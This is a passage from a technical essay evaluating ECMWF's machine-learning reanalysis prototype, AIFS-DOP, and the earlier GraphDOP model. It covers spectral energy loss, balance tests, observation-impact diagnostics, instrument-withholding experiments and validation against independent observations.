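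In the real atmosphere, most of the energy is in waves thousands of kilometres long. From those wavelengths down to a few hundred kilometres, each halving of the wavelength reduces the energy per wavenumber (the number of waves that fit around the Earth) by a factor of about eight. A smoothed dataset matches this pattern at long wavelengths but has too little energy at short ones. If it has a quarter of the expected energy at a wavelength of 500 km, wind variations at that scale are half as strong as they should be.

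Averaging over possible winds makes the estimated wind vary less, as it does for geopotential height in the storm tracks, and this removes kinetic energy. In the example of the two lows, the true kinetic energy halfway between them is 800 joules per kilogram in either case, but the averaged map has none there. The loss is far smaller in most places because the observations determine the large-scale wind fairly well. They determine small features much less well, so most of the missing energy is at short wavelengths.

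Part of the deficit may come from the prototype's 112 km grid, which cannot represent waves shorter than 224 km. If ECMWF calculated ERA5's energy on its full 31 km grid, the prototype would lack the energy at those shorter wavelengths however it was trained. A fairer comparison would first average ERA5's winds to 112 km. Any remaining deficit would then come from the training or from missing observations.

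A correct spectrum would not prove that the maps are accurate. A map of the wrong day's weather also has a realistic spectrum, and adding random noise to the winds could restore the missing energy while making every map less accurate.

### Other losses and finer grids

ECMWF expects these results to guide changes to the training data, loss function, architecture and resolution. Boucher and colleagues name one candidate for the loss, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). It requires the network to produce several different estimates, called members. For two members, x₁ and x₂, and an observation y, one version of the score is

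½ (|x₁ − y| + |x₂ − y|) − ½ |x₁ − x₂|

A lower score is better. The first part of the score rises as the members get further from the observation, and the second part lowers the score as they differ more from each other. If both members give a pressure of 980 hPa at A, the score is always 20. If each member independently gives 960 or 1000 hPa with equal probability, the expected score is 20 − 10 = 10, so averaging the two possibilities no longer improves the network's score.

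ECMWF has used a version of this score to train a forecasting model on complete maps. *AIFS-CRPS* (2024) reports that the model does not smooth its fields and keeps realistic variability even in long forecasts. This is a good reason to try the score on AIFS-DOP, though sparse observations give the network fewer examples of fine structure to learn from.

A sharper map has a larger expected error. In the earlier example, a single member that places the low at A or B at random has an expected squared error of 800, twice that of the average. Averaging many members reduces the error but brings back the smooth map. The members would still be useful for a reanalysis, because the differences between them indicate where the observations leave the weather uncertain.

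Shorter time steps, which made GraphDOP's forecasts sharper, may also help. ECMWF already runs a real-time version on a grid of about 30 km. A reanalysis at that spacing should better represent the atmospheric river and the stronger winds of ordinary storms, but Irma's core would still be less than two grid lengths across.

### Four cases from 42 years

The prototype does not fail completely on these four events, but they are too few to establish how often it succeeds. Even if they were a random sample, a method that missed one event in four would get all four right 32% of the time (0.75⁴). ECMWF's scientists instead chose them because they are famous. Famous events may be harder than most, since extreme weather is difficult to reconstruct, and the inclusion of Irma suggests that the scientists did not pick only events that the prototype reconstructed well. But none of the four tests the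 hardest conditions, such as a storm over the Southern Ocean in the early 1980s.

The same problem affects the evaluation of AI forecasts. Rivera welcomes the good forecast of Storm Boelo but adds that one episode cannot replace systematic evaluation. *Do AI models predict storm impacts as accurately as physics-based models?* (2025) points out that most evaluations cover average conditions or single extreme events, and instead examines a series of Atlantic storms in February 2020. Storm series also matter for a reanalysis, because a flood often depends on the rain from several storms in a row.

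*Extreme Weather Bench* (2026) evaluates forecasts of high-impact weather more systematically, using a purpose-built, multi-year archive of forecasts from three AI models, all started from ECMWF analyses. For the prototype, ECMWF could use the best tracks of all tropical cyclones from 1981 to 2022 to count how many appear in the maps and measure how far they are from their true positions. It could also search the maps for cyclones that never existed, an error that testing only famous storms cannot reveal.

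## Tests of whether wind, pressure and temperature fit together physically

Because AIFS-DOP has no equations that tie wind, pressure and temperature together, it could in principle produce a good wind map and a good pressure map that contradict each other. ECMWF's scientists tested for this in two ways, by examining the balance between wind and geopotential and by examining how temperature, wind and geopotential vary together around large weather systems. ECMWF reports the results in words, without figures.

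The tests address a common worry about methods that map observations straight to a grid. At a workshop of ECMWF and the European Space Agency, Penny described a "hallucination trap" in which such methods fill the gaps with fine detail that has no dynamical balance. AIFS-DOP is less prone to this than a pure interpolator because it also learns how weather moves, but its design does not rule it out. The problem would matter to users because a weather model started from a map whose winds did not match its pressures would produce spurious waves in its first hours as the air adjusted.

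### Geostrophic balance

Differences in pressure push air from high to low pressure, while the Earth's rotation deflects moving air to the right in the northern hemisphere and to the left in the southern (the Coriolis effect). When the wind blows along the lines of equal pressure at the right speed, the two forces cancel. Meteorologists call this geostrophic balance. On a surface of constant pressure it takes the form

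∂Φ/∂x = f v  ∂Φ/∂y = −f u  with f = 2Ω sin φ

The geopotential Φ is the height of the pressure surface multiplied by the acceleration due to gravity, g. The distances x and y run east and north, and u and v are the eastward and northward winds. The Coriolis parameter f depends on the latitude φ and on the Earth's rotation rate Ω, which is 7.29 × 10⁻⁵ radians per second. If the height changes by Δz over a distance Δs, the geostrophic wind speed is gΔz/(fΔs).

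Suppose that the 500 hPa surface drops by 100 m over 500 km. The wind that balances this slope depends strongly on latitude:

| Latitude | f (10⁻⁴ per second) | Geostrophic wind |
|---|---|---|
| 60° | 1.26 | 16 m/s |
| 45° | 1.03 | 19 m/s |
| 15° | 0.38 | 52 m/s |
| 5° | 0.13 | 154 m/s |

The last value is unrealistic because the balance breaks down near the equator, where f approaches zero, so height differences there stay small and other processes determine the wind. The balance also breaks down near the ground, where friction slows the air and lets it drift towards low pressure. *Reconstructing Boundary Layer Wind Profiles with Machine Learning* (2026), which estimates low-level winds from radiosonde data, therefore uses the geostrophic wind only as a condition at the top of the frictional layer.

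Strongly curved flow also departs from geostrophic balance. Air circling a low needs a net inward force, so the Coriolis force must be weaker than the pressure force and the wind slower than geostrophic. Around a high, the wind is faster than geostrophic. At 45° latitude, a slope that gives a wind of 19 m/s in straight flow gives 16 m/s around a low and 25 m/s around a high when the path has a radius of 1,000 km.

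A dataset in perfect geostrophic balance everywhere would therefore be wrong. Pasquini, Baatsen and colleagues (2026) make the same point about balances in general in *Assessing the ability of a stretched-grid deep-learning weather prediction model*. They write that departures from balance are part of how weather develops, so a test should check whether the departures are realistic in size and location.

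### Calculating the Earth's rotation from the maps

ECMWF's scientists included the change of the Coriolis effect with latitude in their test. They probably used a formula that Lean and colleagues give in their slides on AI-DOP, or something close to it. It treats f as unknown and calculates it from the dataset's own wind and geopotential:

f(derived) = (v ∂Φ/∂x − u ∂Φ/∂y) / (u² + v²)

This is the value of f that best fits the two balance equations by least squares. If the fields are consistent, it should follow 2Ω sin φ, which is negative in the southern hemisphere, zero at the equator and positive in the northern hemisphere.

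In the earlier example of the 100 m slope at 45° N, a west wind of 19 m/s in the dataset gives a derived f of 1.03 × 10⁻⁴ per second, the correct value for that latitude. If the wind is only 15 m/s, the derived f is 1.31 × 10⁻⁴, the value for 64° N. Curvature also changes the derived f, to 1.20 × 10⁻⁴ in the example of the low and 0.78 × 10⁻⁴ in the example of the high, but these errors largely cancel in an average over many weather systems.

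ECMWF's scientists never gave AIFS-DOP this formula. According to *Learning from nature*, its predecessor GraphDOP receives the latitude of each observation, and a network with that input can learn that the same slope goes with a stronger wind at 15° than at 45°. To learn this, it needs examples from many latitudes. Radiosondes are the obvious source, since GraphDOP's training data include height, temperature and wind from the same balloons. A single balloon cannot show a slope, so the network needs groups of balloons a few hundred kilometres apart. Such groups are common over Europe and rare over the southern oceans, so a curve that follows 2Ω sin φ in both hemispheres would suggest that the network applies the relation even where it had few examples.

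The prototype reportedly reproduces "many of the expected dynamical relationships and spatial patterns". This wording allows for exceptions, and it would be useful to know how close to the equator the derived f stays near the true curve.

Maps from GraphDOP make the result plausible. Boucher and colleagues compared its predicted west–east wind at 200 hPa with the geostrophic wind calculated from its predicted geopotential, and the two agreed. They also noted that its winds depart more from geostrophic balance near the surface, where friction should have this effect. This departure is stronger evidence than the agreement at 200 hPa, because a network that had only learned a fixed rule linking wind to geopotential would get the surface winds wrong. However, the maps come from a different model and can only be judged by eye.

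### Temperature, wind and height around a weather system

Temperature enters through hydrostatic balance, in which the pressure at each level supports the weight of the air above. Warm air is less dense, so a warm layer between two pressures is thicker than a cold one:

z₂ − z₁ = (R T / g) ln(p₁ / p₂)

Here z₁ and z₂ are the heights at which the pressure is p₁ and p₂, T is the layer's mean temperature, and R is the gas constant for air, 287 joules per kilogram per kelvin. Humidity requires a small correction to T. Warming the layer between 1000 and 500 hPa by one kelvin thickens it by about 20 m.

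Combining this with geostrophic balance links temperature to wind. If the layer is 5 K colder 500 km further north, it is about 100 m thinner there. The 500 hPa surface therefore drops about 100 m more towards the north than the 1000 hPa surface. At 45° N, this means the west wind must be about 19 m/s stronger at the top of the layer than at the bottom. This relation, called thermal wind balance, explains why jet streams lie above strong temperature contrasts.

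A common way to examine such relations is to choose a point, find all the days with unusually low 500 hPa heights there, and average the other variables' departures from normal over those days. In the northern hemisphere, theory predicts winds that circle the point anticlockwise and cold air in the troposphere below. A low that is still growing should also lean westwards with height. Its coldest air should lie somewhat west of the surface centre, where northerly winds bring it in, with warm air to the east. The stratosphere above the low should be warmer than normal.

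In its second test, ECMWF looked for patterns of this kind, and its general conclusion applies to them. The westward lean would be the most convincing of these patterns if the prototype reproduces it. Simply smoothing measurements around a low could produce cold air and circling winds, but the lean depends on an offset between the pressure and temperature patterns, and growing storms get their energy from that offset.

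Agreement between temperature and height is limited evidence of a network's skill, because the radiosonde data it receives already obey the hydrostatic equation. The software that processes these data has long used the equation to calculate heights from pressure, temperature and humidity. Wind is derived independently from the balloon's drift, so its relationship to the other variables is not built into the data in this way.

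The link from temperature to wind is important for systems like AIFS-DOP because satellite sounders provide plenty of information on temperature but hardly any on wind. *An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency* (2026), a study of four AI weather models, explains that temperature observations can improve the wind if a system has learned these balances. It also cites older work in which this was possible at low latitudes only if temperature errors were below about 0.25 °C, a limit roughly ten times stricter than at 49° N. The tropics are harder because the same temperature error changes the balanced wind more there. An error of 1 K in the temperature difference across 500 km changes the balanced wind at 500 hPa by 4 m/s at 45° and by 11 m/s at 15°. The network therefore has to rely more on direct wind measurements in the tropics, which may contribute to its weaker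 north–south circulation.

### Balanced maps can still be wrong

Consistency tests compare a dataset's variables only with each other, so they cannot detect an error that all the variables share. For example, if everything on an ERA5 map were moved 10° east, the wind and height would fit together exactly as well as before, because the Coriolis parameter f depends only on latitude, but every storm at 45° latitude would be almost 800 km out of place.

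A test of geostrophic balance doesn't detect the smoothing that comes from squared-error training. The balance is linear, so the average of several balanced maps is also balanced. For example, the averaged map of the two possible lows passes the test because it has neither wind nor a pressure slope halfway between them. A network that reverts to typical weather where it has no observations, as GraphDOP did in one experiment, would also pass.

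*Run it Back* (2026) shows that a balance test can largely miss winds that are too weak if the height slopes weaken with them. It compares two AI models that generate the weather leading up to a known final state, for three events including Hurricane Sandy. The test measures the ageostrophic fraction, which is the average speed of the wind left after subtracting the geostrophic wind, divided by the average total wind speed. Rewind-AR's fraction was within 0.005 of ERA5's when averaged over each sequence, although at the time furthest from the known state its winds were 1.1–1.8 m/s too weak and its height slopes had weakened too. The test detected the error in the other model, cBottle-video, whose fraction was 0.06–0.09 too high because it lost 1.6–2.2 m/s of total wind speed but only 0.5–0.8 m/s of geostrophic speed.

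Pasquini and colleagues found that Bris, a Norwegian AI model with a 2.5 km grid over Scandinavia and nearby areas, disrupted several balances far more than a physical model did during the storm Poly in July 2023, even though its RMSE was relatively good. The main cause was fine-scale noise in its maps. On a 2.5 km grid, a false height difference of 1 m between points two grid lengths apart implies a false wind of 19 m/s at 45° latitude. On the prototype's 112 km grid, the same error implies only 0.4 m/s, so the test is much easier for the prototype to pass.

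The grid also affects comparisons with ERA5, whose finer maps contain more of the small features that depart from balance. *Extremes on Rewind* (2026) addresses a milder version of this problem by regridding ERA5 in the same way as its AI model's output. It also limits its test to latitudes between 30° and 60°, where f is far from zero. ECMWF's check of the change with latitude covers a wider range of latitudes, but its results near the equator will be hard to interpret.

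Large-scale balance may be one of the first things a network learns. Beylich, Tempest and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding*, extracted unfinished forecasts from successive stages inside three AI models. The large-scale flow was in geostrophic balance at every stage, while smaller features came into balance only in the later ones. Yet the forecasts from the earliest stages were poor. In one of the models, Aurora, their squared error for most variables was still 50–85% of the error from assuming that the weather would not change. All three models learned from ERA5, whose weather model had already balanced the data, so AIFS-DOP had the harder task. But the result suggests that large-scale balance is a poor way to tell good maps from mediocre ones.

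Researchers have disagreed about the physical consistency of AI weather models since the first global ones appeared. *On the limitations of data-driven weather forecasting models* (Bonavita, 2023) examined Pangu-Weather, a model trained on ERA5. Pasquini and colleagues cite the later journal version of that paper for the view that such models lack the consistency of physics-based ones, and they cite research by Hakim and Masanam for the view that the models may have learned real atmospheric dynamics. These views are easier to reconcile if different scales are considered separately, because Bonavita's criticism mostly concerns features smaller than the large weather systems.

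Passing this test therefore mainly rules out crude faults in the prototype, although failing it would have been serious. A stricter test would compare departures from geostrophic balance, such as whether winds are slower than geostrophic around lows and faster around highs by the right amounts. Averaging preserves the balance but does not preserve these departures in the same way. The test would also be more informative over oceans without radiosondes than over Europe.

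GraphDOP's output also contains an atmospheric tide, a twice-daily rise and fall in surface pressure caused by the sun's heating, which Lean and colleagues map beside ERA5's. A realistic tide is weak evidence that a network has learned the dynamics behind it. Beylich and colleagues found a tidal pattern in GraphCast's output even after bypassing the part of the network that passes information between distant places. They suggest that a network can predict such repeating patterns from position and time of day alone.

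### Conservation of mass, energy and water

ECMWF describes no test of whether the prototype conserves mass, energy or water, and the balance tests cannot replace one. The geostrophic wind mostly flows around highs and lows without piling up air. Vertical motion, and with it most rain, depends on the small part of the wind that converges or spreads out. If the wind changes by 1.1 m/s across one 112 km cell throughout a layer 300 hPa deep, air has to rise or sink at about 4 cm/s, which is typical of a mid-latitude storm. An error of that size would barely change the derived Coriolis parameter.

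Checking locally whether mass is conserved would not work with any dataset of this kind. If the average wind leaving a column of air 112 km wide exceeded the wind entering it by just 0.1 m/s, the surface pressure should fall by about 19 hPa in six hours, and no analysis has winds that accurate. Six-hourly maps are also too far apart for calculating rates of change. Pasquini and colleagues had the same problem with Bris.

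Checking the global mass of dry air is much easier. This mass hardly changes, so the global average of surface pressure, minus the small contribution from water vapour, should stay nearly constant from 1981 to 2022. ECMWF could calculate this in minutes from the prototype's surface pressure and humidity. A drift, or a jump when a satellite was replaced, would point to a fault. Water and energy budgets are harder to check because they need evaporation, rainfall and radiation at the surface and at the top of the atmosphere. Few instruments measure evaporation, so a network that learns only from observations has little data from which to learn it. Conventional reanalyses calculate these quantities, but their budgets do not balance either, because each correction towards the observations adds or removes some heat and water.

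## Controlled experiments on the predecessor model, GraphDOP

The finished prototype does not show why the network placed a particular low where it did. ECMWF's scientists have studied such questions in the earlier observation-only model, GraphDOP, mostly by changing its inputs or calculating how its output would respond to a change. *Learning from nature* includes an experiment with a network that received images from a single type of satellite instrument. In *Using data assimilation tools to dissect GraphDOP* (2025), Laloyaux, Alexe and colleagues traced forecasts back to individual observations. *Learning Coupled Earth System Dynamics with GraphDOP* (2025) examines sea ice, ocean and land in three events, without changing the inputs.

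None of these experiments used AIFS-DOP, but the two models are trained in the same way and have the same kinds of parts, so AIFS-DOP probably also infers quantities that nobody measured and predicts typical weather where it has no data. The ranking of instruments is less likely to carry over, because AIFS-DOP uses a different set of observations, puts them on a grid and receives 30 hours of them instead of 12. It also predicts at most six hours ahead, whereas some GraphDOP results are for forecasts several days ahead.

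| Work | Training period | Test period | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Learning from nature* | January 2013 to June 2022 | January 2023 | Restrict the input to one type of imager; change the viewing angle |
| Laloyaux and colleagues | 2013 to 2021 | January and February 2023, and one storm in November 2022 | Calculate the influence of each observation |
| *Learning Coupled Earth System Dynamics with GraphDOP* | 2000 to 2020 | Three events in 2022 | Compare forecasts with observations and reanalyses |

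### A network that sees one side of the Earth

ECMWF's scientists trained a separate GraphDOP network whose only input was infrared measurements from SEVIRI, an imager on Europe's Meteosat satellites. The two satellites used stayed above the equator at 0° longitude, so they always viewed the same side of the Earth. The infrared channels mainly respond to cloud tops, the surface, and water vapour in the middle and upper troposphere. The training targets still included observations from weather stations and radiosondes, as well as satellite winds, from the whole globe. The network could therefore learn which winds and pressures accompany a pattern of cloud, but it received no measurements of wind or pressure when it made a prediction.

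For 6 January 2023, the network placed a deep low south of Iceland quite accurately and got its depth about right. It also reproduced the jet stream and the warm and cold air wrapped around the low. SEVIRI does not measure surface pressure, or temperature at 850 hPa (about 1.5 km up), so the network must have inferred both from the images. An experienced forecaster can do something similar with a satellite picture. *Learning from nature* does not establish how the network obtained the upper winds. The network may have followed features from one image to the next or associated certain cloud patterns with a jet.

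On the other side of the Earth, the predicted maps were smooth, with mostly west–east flow. They lacked the deep lows over the North Pacific and the branch of the jet stream north of the Himalayas. The scientists calculated the RMSE at each longitude for all the 12-hour predictions in January 2023, against ECMWF's operational analyses. Within SEVIRI's view, the errors in upper wind and surface pressure were much smaller than those of a climatology, which predicts average weather every day, but outside it they were roughly as large. This is good evidence that the model got the low near Iceland from the images, because knowledge of typical January weather would have helped just as much over the Pacific.

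The predictions also had some skill between 70° and 100° E, slightly outside the satellite's view. Mid-latitude weather generally moves east, carrying information with it. Air in a 40 m/s jet travels about 1,700 km in 12 hours, or 20° of longitude at 40° N. Over AIFS-DOP's 30-hour input, it would travel 50°. A longer input should therefore help fill gaps downwind of good observations, but less so in the tropics, where winds are lighter.

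The test covers a single January, and its published error curves are only for upper wind and surface pressure. Wind near the surface may be much harder to infer. *Detecting Weather Fronts from Satellite Observations* (Dravilas, Stoicescu and colleagues, 2026) used geostationary infrared images of the North Atlantic and Europe. Its model's internal representation of the images explained 88% of the variance in temperature but only 23% of the variance in low-level wind, so typical errors were 35% and 88% of the standard deviation (the square roots of 0.12 and 0.77). GraphDOP was trained to predict surface wind and might do better, but a reconstruction based mainly on infrared data would probably be least accurate for surface wind.

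### Signs of a common internal state

GraphDOP has a separate decoder for each type of observation. If its latent state represents a cloud, the decoders should all put that cloud in the same place. In a forecast from 12 January 2023, the predicted infrared measurements, visible images and weather station reports of cloud cover showed matching cloud structures. The station decoder produced detailed cloud over the South Pacific, where stations rarely report. The sunlit areas in the visible images had been dark 12 hours earlier, so the information about their clouds must have come from other instruments.

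This is one forecast, judged by eye. Its faults include odd clear patches in the cloud map over the western United States and North Africa, possibly linked to individual stations.

The viewing angle provides a more rigorous test. The microwave sounder ATMS scans from side to side. Near the edge of a scan, the radiation takes a longer, slanted path through the air, so the measurement represents a higher layer. For one temperature channel, this changes the brightness temperature by about 10 K, which can far exceed the effect of the weather. Over 24 forecasts in January 2023, GraphDOP's typical error in this channel was about 0.2 K at every angle. When the scientists set the angle to zero for every predicted measurement, the stripes along the satellite's track vanished and the contrasts between air masses became visible. The network had learned to separate the effect of the angle from the state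 of the air, though it may have learned only an average correction for each angle, which would be less accurate in unusual weather.

*Learning from nature* relies on GraphDOP's output, which is less direct evidence of what a network represents than the intermediate stages that Beylich and colleagues decoded. The difference matters little for a reanalysis, because its users need accurate output regardless of the network's internal state.

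GraphDOP can also develop a storm that was barely present in its input, which simple interpolation between measurements could not do. In a forecast from 4 January 2023, with the fuller set of observations, a small disturbance off Newfoundland deepened by about 50 hPa in two days, to below 960 hPa. Its position and strength agreed well with ECMWF's analysis, although a smaller low near Ireland was slightly too weak.

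### Tracing a forecast back to its observations

Laloyaux and colleagues borrowed two diagnostics from data assimilation. One is the sensitivity of a predicted value ŷ to an input observation xⱼ:

sⱼ = ∂ŷ / ∂xⱼ

If sⱼ is 0.02 °C per kelvin, raising that satellite measurement by 1 K raises the predicted temperature by 0.02 °C. Training already works backwards through the network to find how each weight affects the loss. The same software, with the weights held fixed, can calculate the sensitivity to every input in one backward pass. In 4D-Var, this calculation requires an adjoint model, a counterpart of the weather model that traces errors back to the initial conditions.

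To run the diagnostics on a single graphics processor, Laloyaux and colleagues trained a version of GraphDOP with fewer types of observation. They examined its 12-hour forecast of air temperature at Kerguelen, an island in the southern Indian Ocean, for 1 January 2023. Early in training, measurements from an ATMS channel that responds to temperature about 3 km up had little effect on the forecast. By the end, they had a clear effect, strongest west of the island, where the prevailing wind comes from. The band of latitudes where the measurements had any influence had widened from 32–74° S to 18–90° S.

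They also studied the storm that hit Ireland on 8 November 2022, which had begun as Hurricane Martin. The 24-hour forecast of surface pressure in Ireland depended most on humidity measurements slightly to the west, around the storm. For the 48- and 72-hour forecasts, the influential measurements lay further west, around the low-pressure systems over the Atlantic. This makes physical sense because water vapour moves with the air and can reveal its motion. But this is only one storm, and Laloyaux and colleagues call their comparison with the workings of a weather model speculative. Sensitivity also shows only how much a measurement could change the forecast, not whether the change would improve it.

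### How much each instrument helps

Forecast sensitivity-based observation impact, or FSOI, estimates whether an observation made the forecast better. It needs a measure of the forecast error:

e(x) = (M(x) − r)ᵀ C (M(x) − r)

Here M(x) is the forecast made from the input x, r is the set of later observations used as a reference, and C determines which errors count and how much. Let xᵃ be the observations in the current window, and xᵇ the values that GraphDOP predicted for them from the previous window. The change in error from using the real observations is approximately

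e(xᵃ) − e(xᵇ) ≈ (xᵃ − xᵇ)ᵀ [M_bᵀ C (M(xᵇ) − r) + M_aᵀ C (M(xᵃ) − r)]

M_b and M_a contain the derivatives of the forecast at xᵇ and xᵃ. The right-hand side is a sum with one term per observation, and each term is that observation's FSOI. A negative value means the observation reduced the error.

For example, suppose a network forecasts 0.5x₁ + 0.3x₂. The predicted inputs are both 0, the observed ones are 2 and −1, and the correct forecast is 1. The predicted inputs give a forecast of 0 and a squared error of 1. The observed inputs give a forecast of 0.7 and a squared error of 0.09. The formula splits the change in error, −0.91, into −1.30 for x₁ and +0.39 for x₂. The measurement of x₂ gets a bad score even if it was perfectly accurate, because the network responded to it by moving the forecast away from the correct value.

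Most types of observation reduced GraphDOP's 12-hour forecast error on average over January and February 2023. Two ATMS channels, one sensitive to the surface and one to humidity, were among the observations that reduced it most. Two other ATMS channels increased the error, perhaps because they mix surface and atmospheric signals that are hard to separate. Surface-pressure reports from remote places, including the oceans, had more effect than those from Europe and the United States. Measurements near the end of the 12-hour window tended to reduce the error more than earlier ones, as they do in 4D-Var.

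The ranking depends on the measure of error. Laloyaux and colleagues gave all the reference observations equal weight, so the most numerous types dominate the total. This favours instruments that help predict satellite radiances, including the radiances they measure themselves. When they counted only errors in one radiosonde variable at one level, the radiosondes' own measurements of that variable contributed most at 12 hours. Temperature measurements also improved predictions of wind, and ATMS temperature channels improved those of temperature, wind and height. At 36 hours the microwave data mattered more.

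The change is clearest for temperature at 850 hPa at the few radiosonde stations around the Antarctic coast:

| Observation | Size of contribution, 1-day forecast | Size of contribution, 4-day forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Radiosonde temperature at 850 hPa | 3% | 0.5% |
| One infrared channel of IASI | 2% | 3% |
| One surface and humidity channel of ATMS | 1% | 2% |

Short forecasts are more relevant to a reanalysis, and the radiosondes do well in those. But the test measures errors only where radiosondes exist, so it cannot show how much a radiosonde improves the map over an ocean 2,000 km away, which is what matters in a poorly observed decade.

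FSOI can also mislead if the model has a bias. This version of GraphDOP was a few tenths of a kelvin too cold over northern Canada. Observations colder than its forecast tended to reinforce the bias and therefore score badly, even when they were accurate, so discarding data based on FSOI alone could remove good measurements.

### Taking whole instruments away

Going back to 1981 means losing entire types of instrument, which may have a different effect from many small changes combined. McNally, Alexe and colleagues tested this in *Skillful weather predictions from observations alone* (2025) by withholding one group of observations at a time from June to August 2022. They had trained the AI-DOP model on the full set of observations from 2004 to 2021 and did not retrain it. They ran similar experiments with the IFS.

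AI-DOP lost much more accuracy than the IFS in four-day temperature forecasts for the northern hemisphere. It depended especially strongly on microwave radiances. This may be partly because it had fewer other observations to use. AI-DOP had 17 channels from one IASI instrument and no radio occultations, while the IFS had 220 channels from each of two IASI instruments. The IFS also has physical equations to limit the loss of accuracy. McNally and colleagues describe the results as preliminary and suggest that training or fine-tuning AI-DOP without the missing data might help.

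ECMWF ran comparable experiments with AIFS, starting its forecasts from the IFS's analyses rather than from observations alone. AIFS was also usually more sensitive than the IFS to missing observations, and its percentage increase in error was up to twice the IFS's in the tropics. This may be because withholding an instrument makes the input less like the training data.

McNally and colleagues got a more hopeful result when they trained one network with data from the AMSU-A sounder on the Metop-A satellite and another without them. They tested both on a period when that sounder provided no data, and the network trained with its data made better forecasts. Data from old satellites can thus improve later maps, and it seems reasonable to expect data from modern satellites to improve maps of the 1980s. However, other AMSU-A instruments were still flying during the test, and the benefit could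 be smaller when the old and new instruments differ as much as MSU and IASI.

The same slides show that AI-DOP's microwave radiances were corrected for bias using ERA5 and that its satellite winds had passed ERA5's quality control, which weakens the phrase "observations alone". The archive formats suggested that the prototype used uncorrected radiances, but this is now less certain. If it used the same corrections, some of its agreement with ERA5 on temperature came from ERA5. The corrections would also have removed some of the jumps between satellites, so the prototype's smooth record would be weaker evidence that the network can handle those jumps itself. *Learning from nature* leaves open whether a network can do without such corrections.

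### Sea ice, ocean and land

*Learning Coupled Earth System Dynamics with GraphDOP* examines whether one network can represent interactions that conventional systems handle with separate, linked models. Each of its three forecasts starts from 12 hours of observations.

The ten-day Arctic forecast began on 20 October 2022 and covered a period when ice spread quickly in the Laptev and East Siberian Seas and in northern Baffin Bay. GraphDOP was not trained on ice maps. It relied mainly on microwave brightness temperature, which is higher over ice than over open water because ice emits more strongly at these wavelengths. The forecast captured the overall growth and compared well with the ORAS6 reanalysis. It had too little ice in Baffin Bay and the eastern East Siberian Sea and too much in the Kara Sea, apparently because of errors in the forecast winds and air temperatures. Ice spreads in much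 the same way along the Siberian coast every autumn, so a comparison with typical October growth would show how much of the forecast's success went beyond reproducing the usual seasonal pattern.

Hurricane Ian is a more convincing case. A hurricane stirs up colder water and leaves a cool track at the sea surface. GraphDOP's forecast started from observations on 24 September 2022, several days before the marked cooling around Florida, so the network could not have copied the cooling from its input. It predicted a sharper and more localised cool track than ERA5's, and satellite-based sea-temperature maps support GraphDOP's version. ERA5 uses daily average sea temperatures, which often lag behind such rapid changes.

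Yet the hurricane's central pressure was much too high throughout the forecast. GraphDOP may therefore have learned that hurricanes leave cool water behind them without accurately learning how the cooling depends on their strength. The paper attributes the weak storm partly to the lack of pressure measurements inside hurricanes. This lack probably also contributes to the weak hurricanes in the prototype. If so, a finer grid would only partly fix them.

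In the third case, GraphDOP forecast the European heatwave of 17 to 20 July 2022 from observations on 16 July. It correctly spread the hot air from Spain and Portugal into France, but predicted air that was too cool and soil that was too wet in southern and eastern England. These two errors are consistent with each other, because evaporation from wet soil uses some of the sun's energy that would otherwise heat the air. GraphDOP had few observations related to soil or vegetation, and its 12-hour input contained little information about a drought that had developed over weeks.

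Like the prototype's four historical events, these cases are too few to show how often the method succeeds. They also do not isolate causes, because the wet soil and cool air could both result from a third error, such as too much cloud. Withholding the soil-moisture measurements, or calculating how sensitive the air temperature is to them, would be a direct test.

### Consequences for the 1980s

Satellite sounders already covered the whole globe in 1981, so the prototype never had to work without observations of an entire hemisphere, as the SEVIRI network did. The SEVIRI network's success within its field of view suggests that a few channels can be enough to locate large lows and jet streams. But SEVIRI observes the same area continuously, whereas a polar-orbiting sounder passes over most places only about twice a day. The SEVIRI network was also trained for the input it received. A network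 trained mainly on recent years would be more like the AI-DOP model that suddenly lost its instruments, and could do much worse.

Retraining GraphDOP on the reduced set of instruments would separate these two problems. Suppose removing the modern instruments from a recent test year raised the temperature error from 1.0 to 1.8 K, and retraining lowered it to 1.3 K. Missing information would then account for 0.3 K of the increase and unfamiliar input for 0.5 K, and better training could remove only the 0.5 K. Data from old instruments are not necessarily unfamiliar, though, because GraphDOP's training data for 2000 to 2020 include an MSU alongside its modern successors.

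Sensitivities could also help users of the prototype. If the estimated wind over part of the Southern Ocean in 1981 hardly responded to any observation in the preceding 30 hours, the estimate would be little more than typical weather the model had learned, even if the map looked realistic. ECMWF could calculate sensitivities for each variable and region and publish them with the dataset. This would partly meet Abel and colleagues' request for an account of how far observations determine each variable.

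## Comparison with independent observations

ECMWF compared the prototype with observations that it had kept out of AIFS-DOP's training and that ERA5 had not assimilated. Such observations can reveal errors that the prototype shares with ERA5, as well as cases where wind and pressure are in balance but the weather is wrong. ECMWF reports that the prototype's errors in upper-level wind are close to ERA5's "at a consistent resolution", and that its errors for some surface variables lie between those of ERA5 and ERA-Interim, ECMWF's previous reanalysis.

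The comparison with independent observations is the strongest test of accuracy that ECMWF describes. But ECMWF's summary of the preprint gives no error in metres per second or kelvin. It also omits which instruments the scientists used and the number, locations and times of the measurements.

### Why neither dataset may have used the observations

Comparison with ordinary station or radiosonde reports would favour ERA5, because assimilation pulls the analysis towards them. In the earlier example, a forecast with an error of 1 K and a thermometer with an error of 2 K gave an analysis with an error of 0.89 K. That analysis typically differs by 1.79 K from the thermometer it assimilated, but by 2.19 K from an equally accurate thermometer that it did not use. Another dataset with the same true error of 0.89 K, made without either thermometer, would differ from both by 2.19 K, so a comparison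 with the first thermometer would make it look clearly worse than the analysis even though it is just as accurate.

AIFS-DOP also has an advantage in the years it was trained on. Rivera writes that the June 2026 paper on the model uses about forty years of observations. If the prototype comes from the same training, the network learned from nearly every year it reconstructs, including years with 1980s instruments. Testing on a year left out of training would remove this advantage but not ERA5's, because ERA5 assimilated that year's observations.

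A measurement that neither system used may still be only partly independent. A station 20 km from one that both systems used is a poor test of the map's quality over an unobserved ocean. If the two stations have the same type of sensor, they may also have the same bias.

### Which observations could qualify

The requirement rules out most of the global network, because ERA5 assimilates the same types of surface, radiosonde, aircraft and satellite-wind data that the real-time version of AIFS-DOP uses. Ten-metre wind over land is a partial exception, because ERA5 does not assimilate it, although AIFS-DOP probably learned from it.

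Field campaigns are an obvious source of independent observations, since AI-DOP's training left out most of their data. However, some campaigns send their measurements to forecasting centres immediately, so ERA5 may have used part of them. For upper-level wind, the scientists could also have used data from Aeolus, a European satellite that measured wind with a laser from 2018 to 2023. ERA5 did not use these data. Near the surface, they could have used national networks that do not share their reports internationally.

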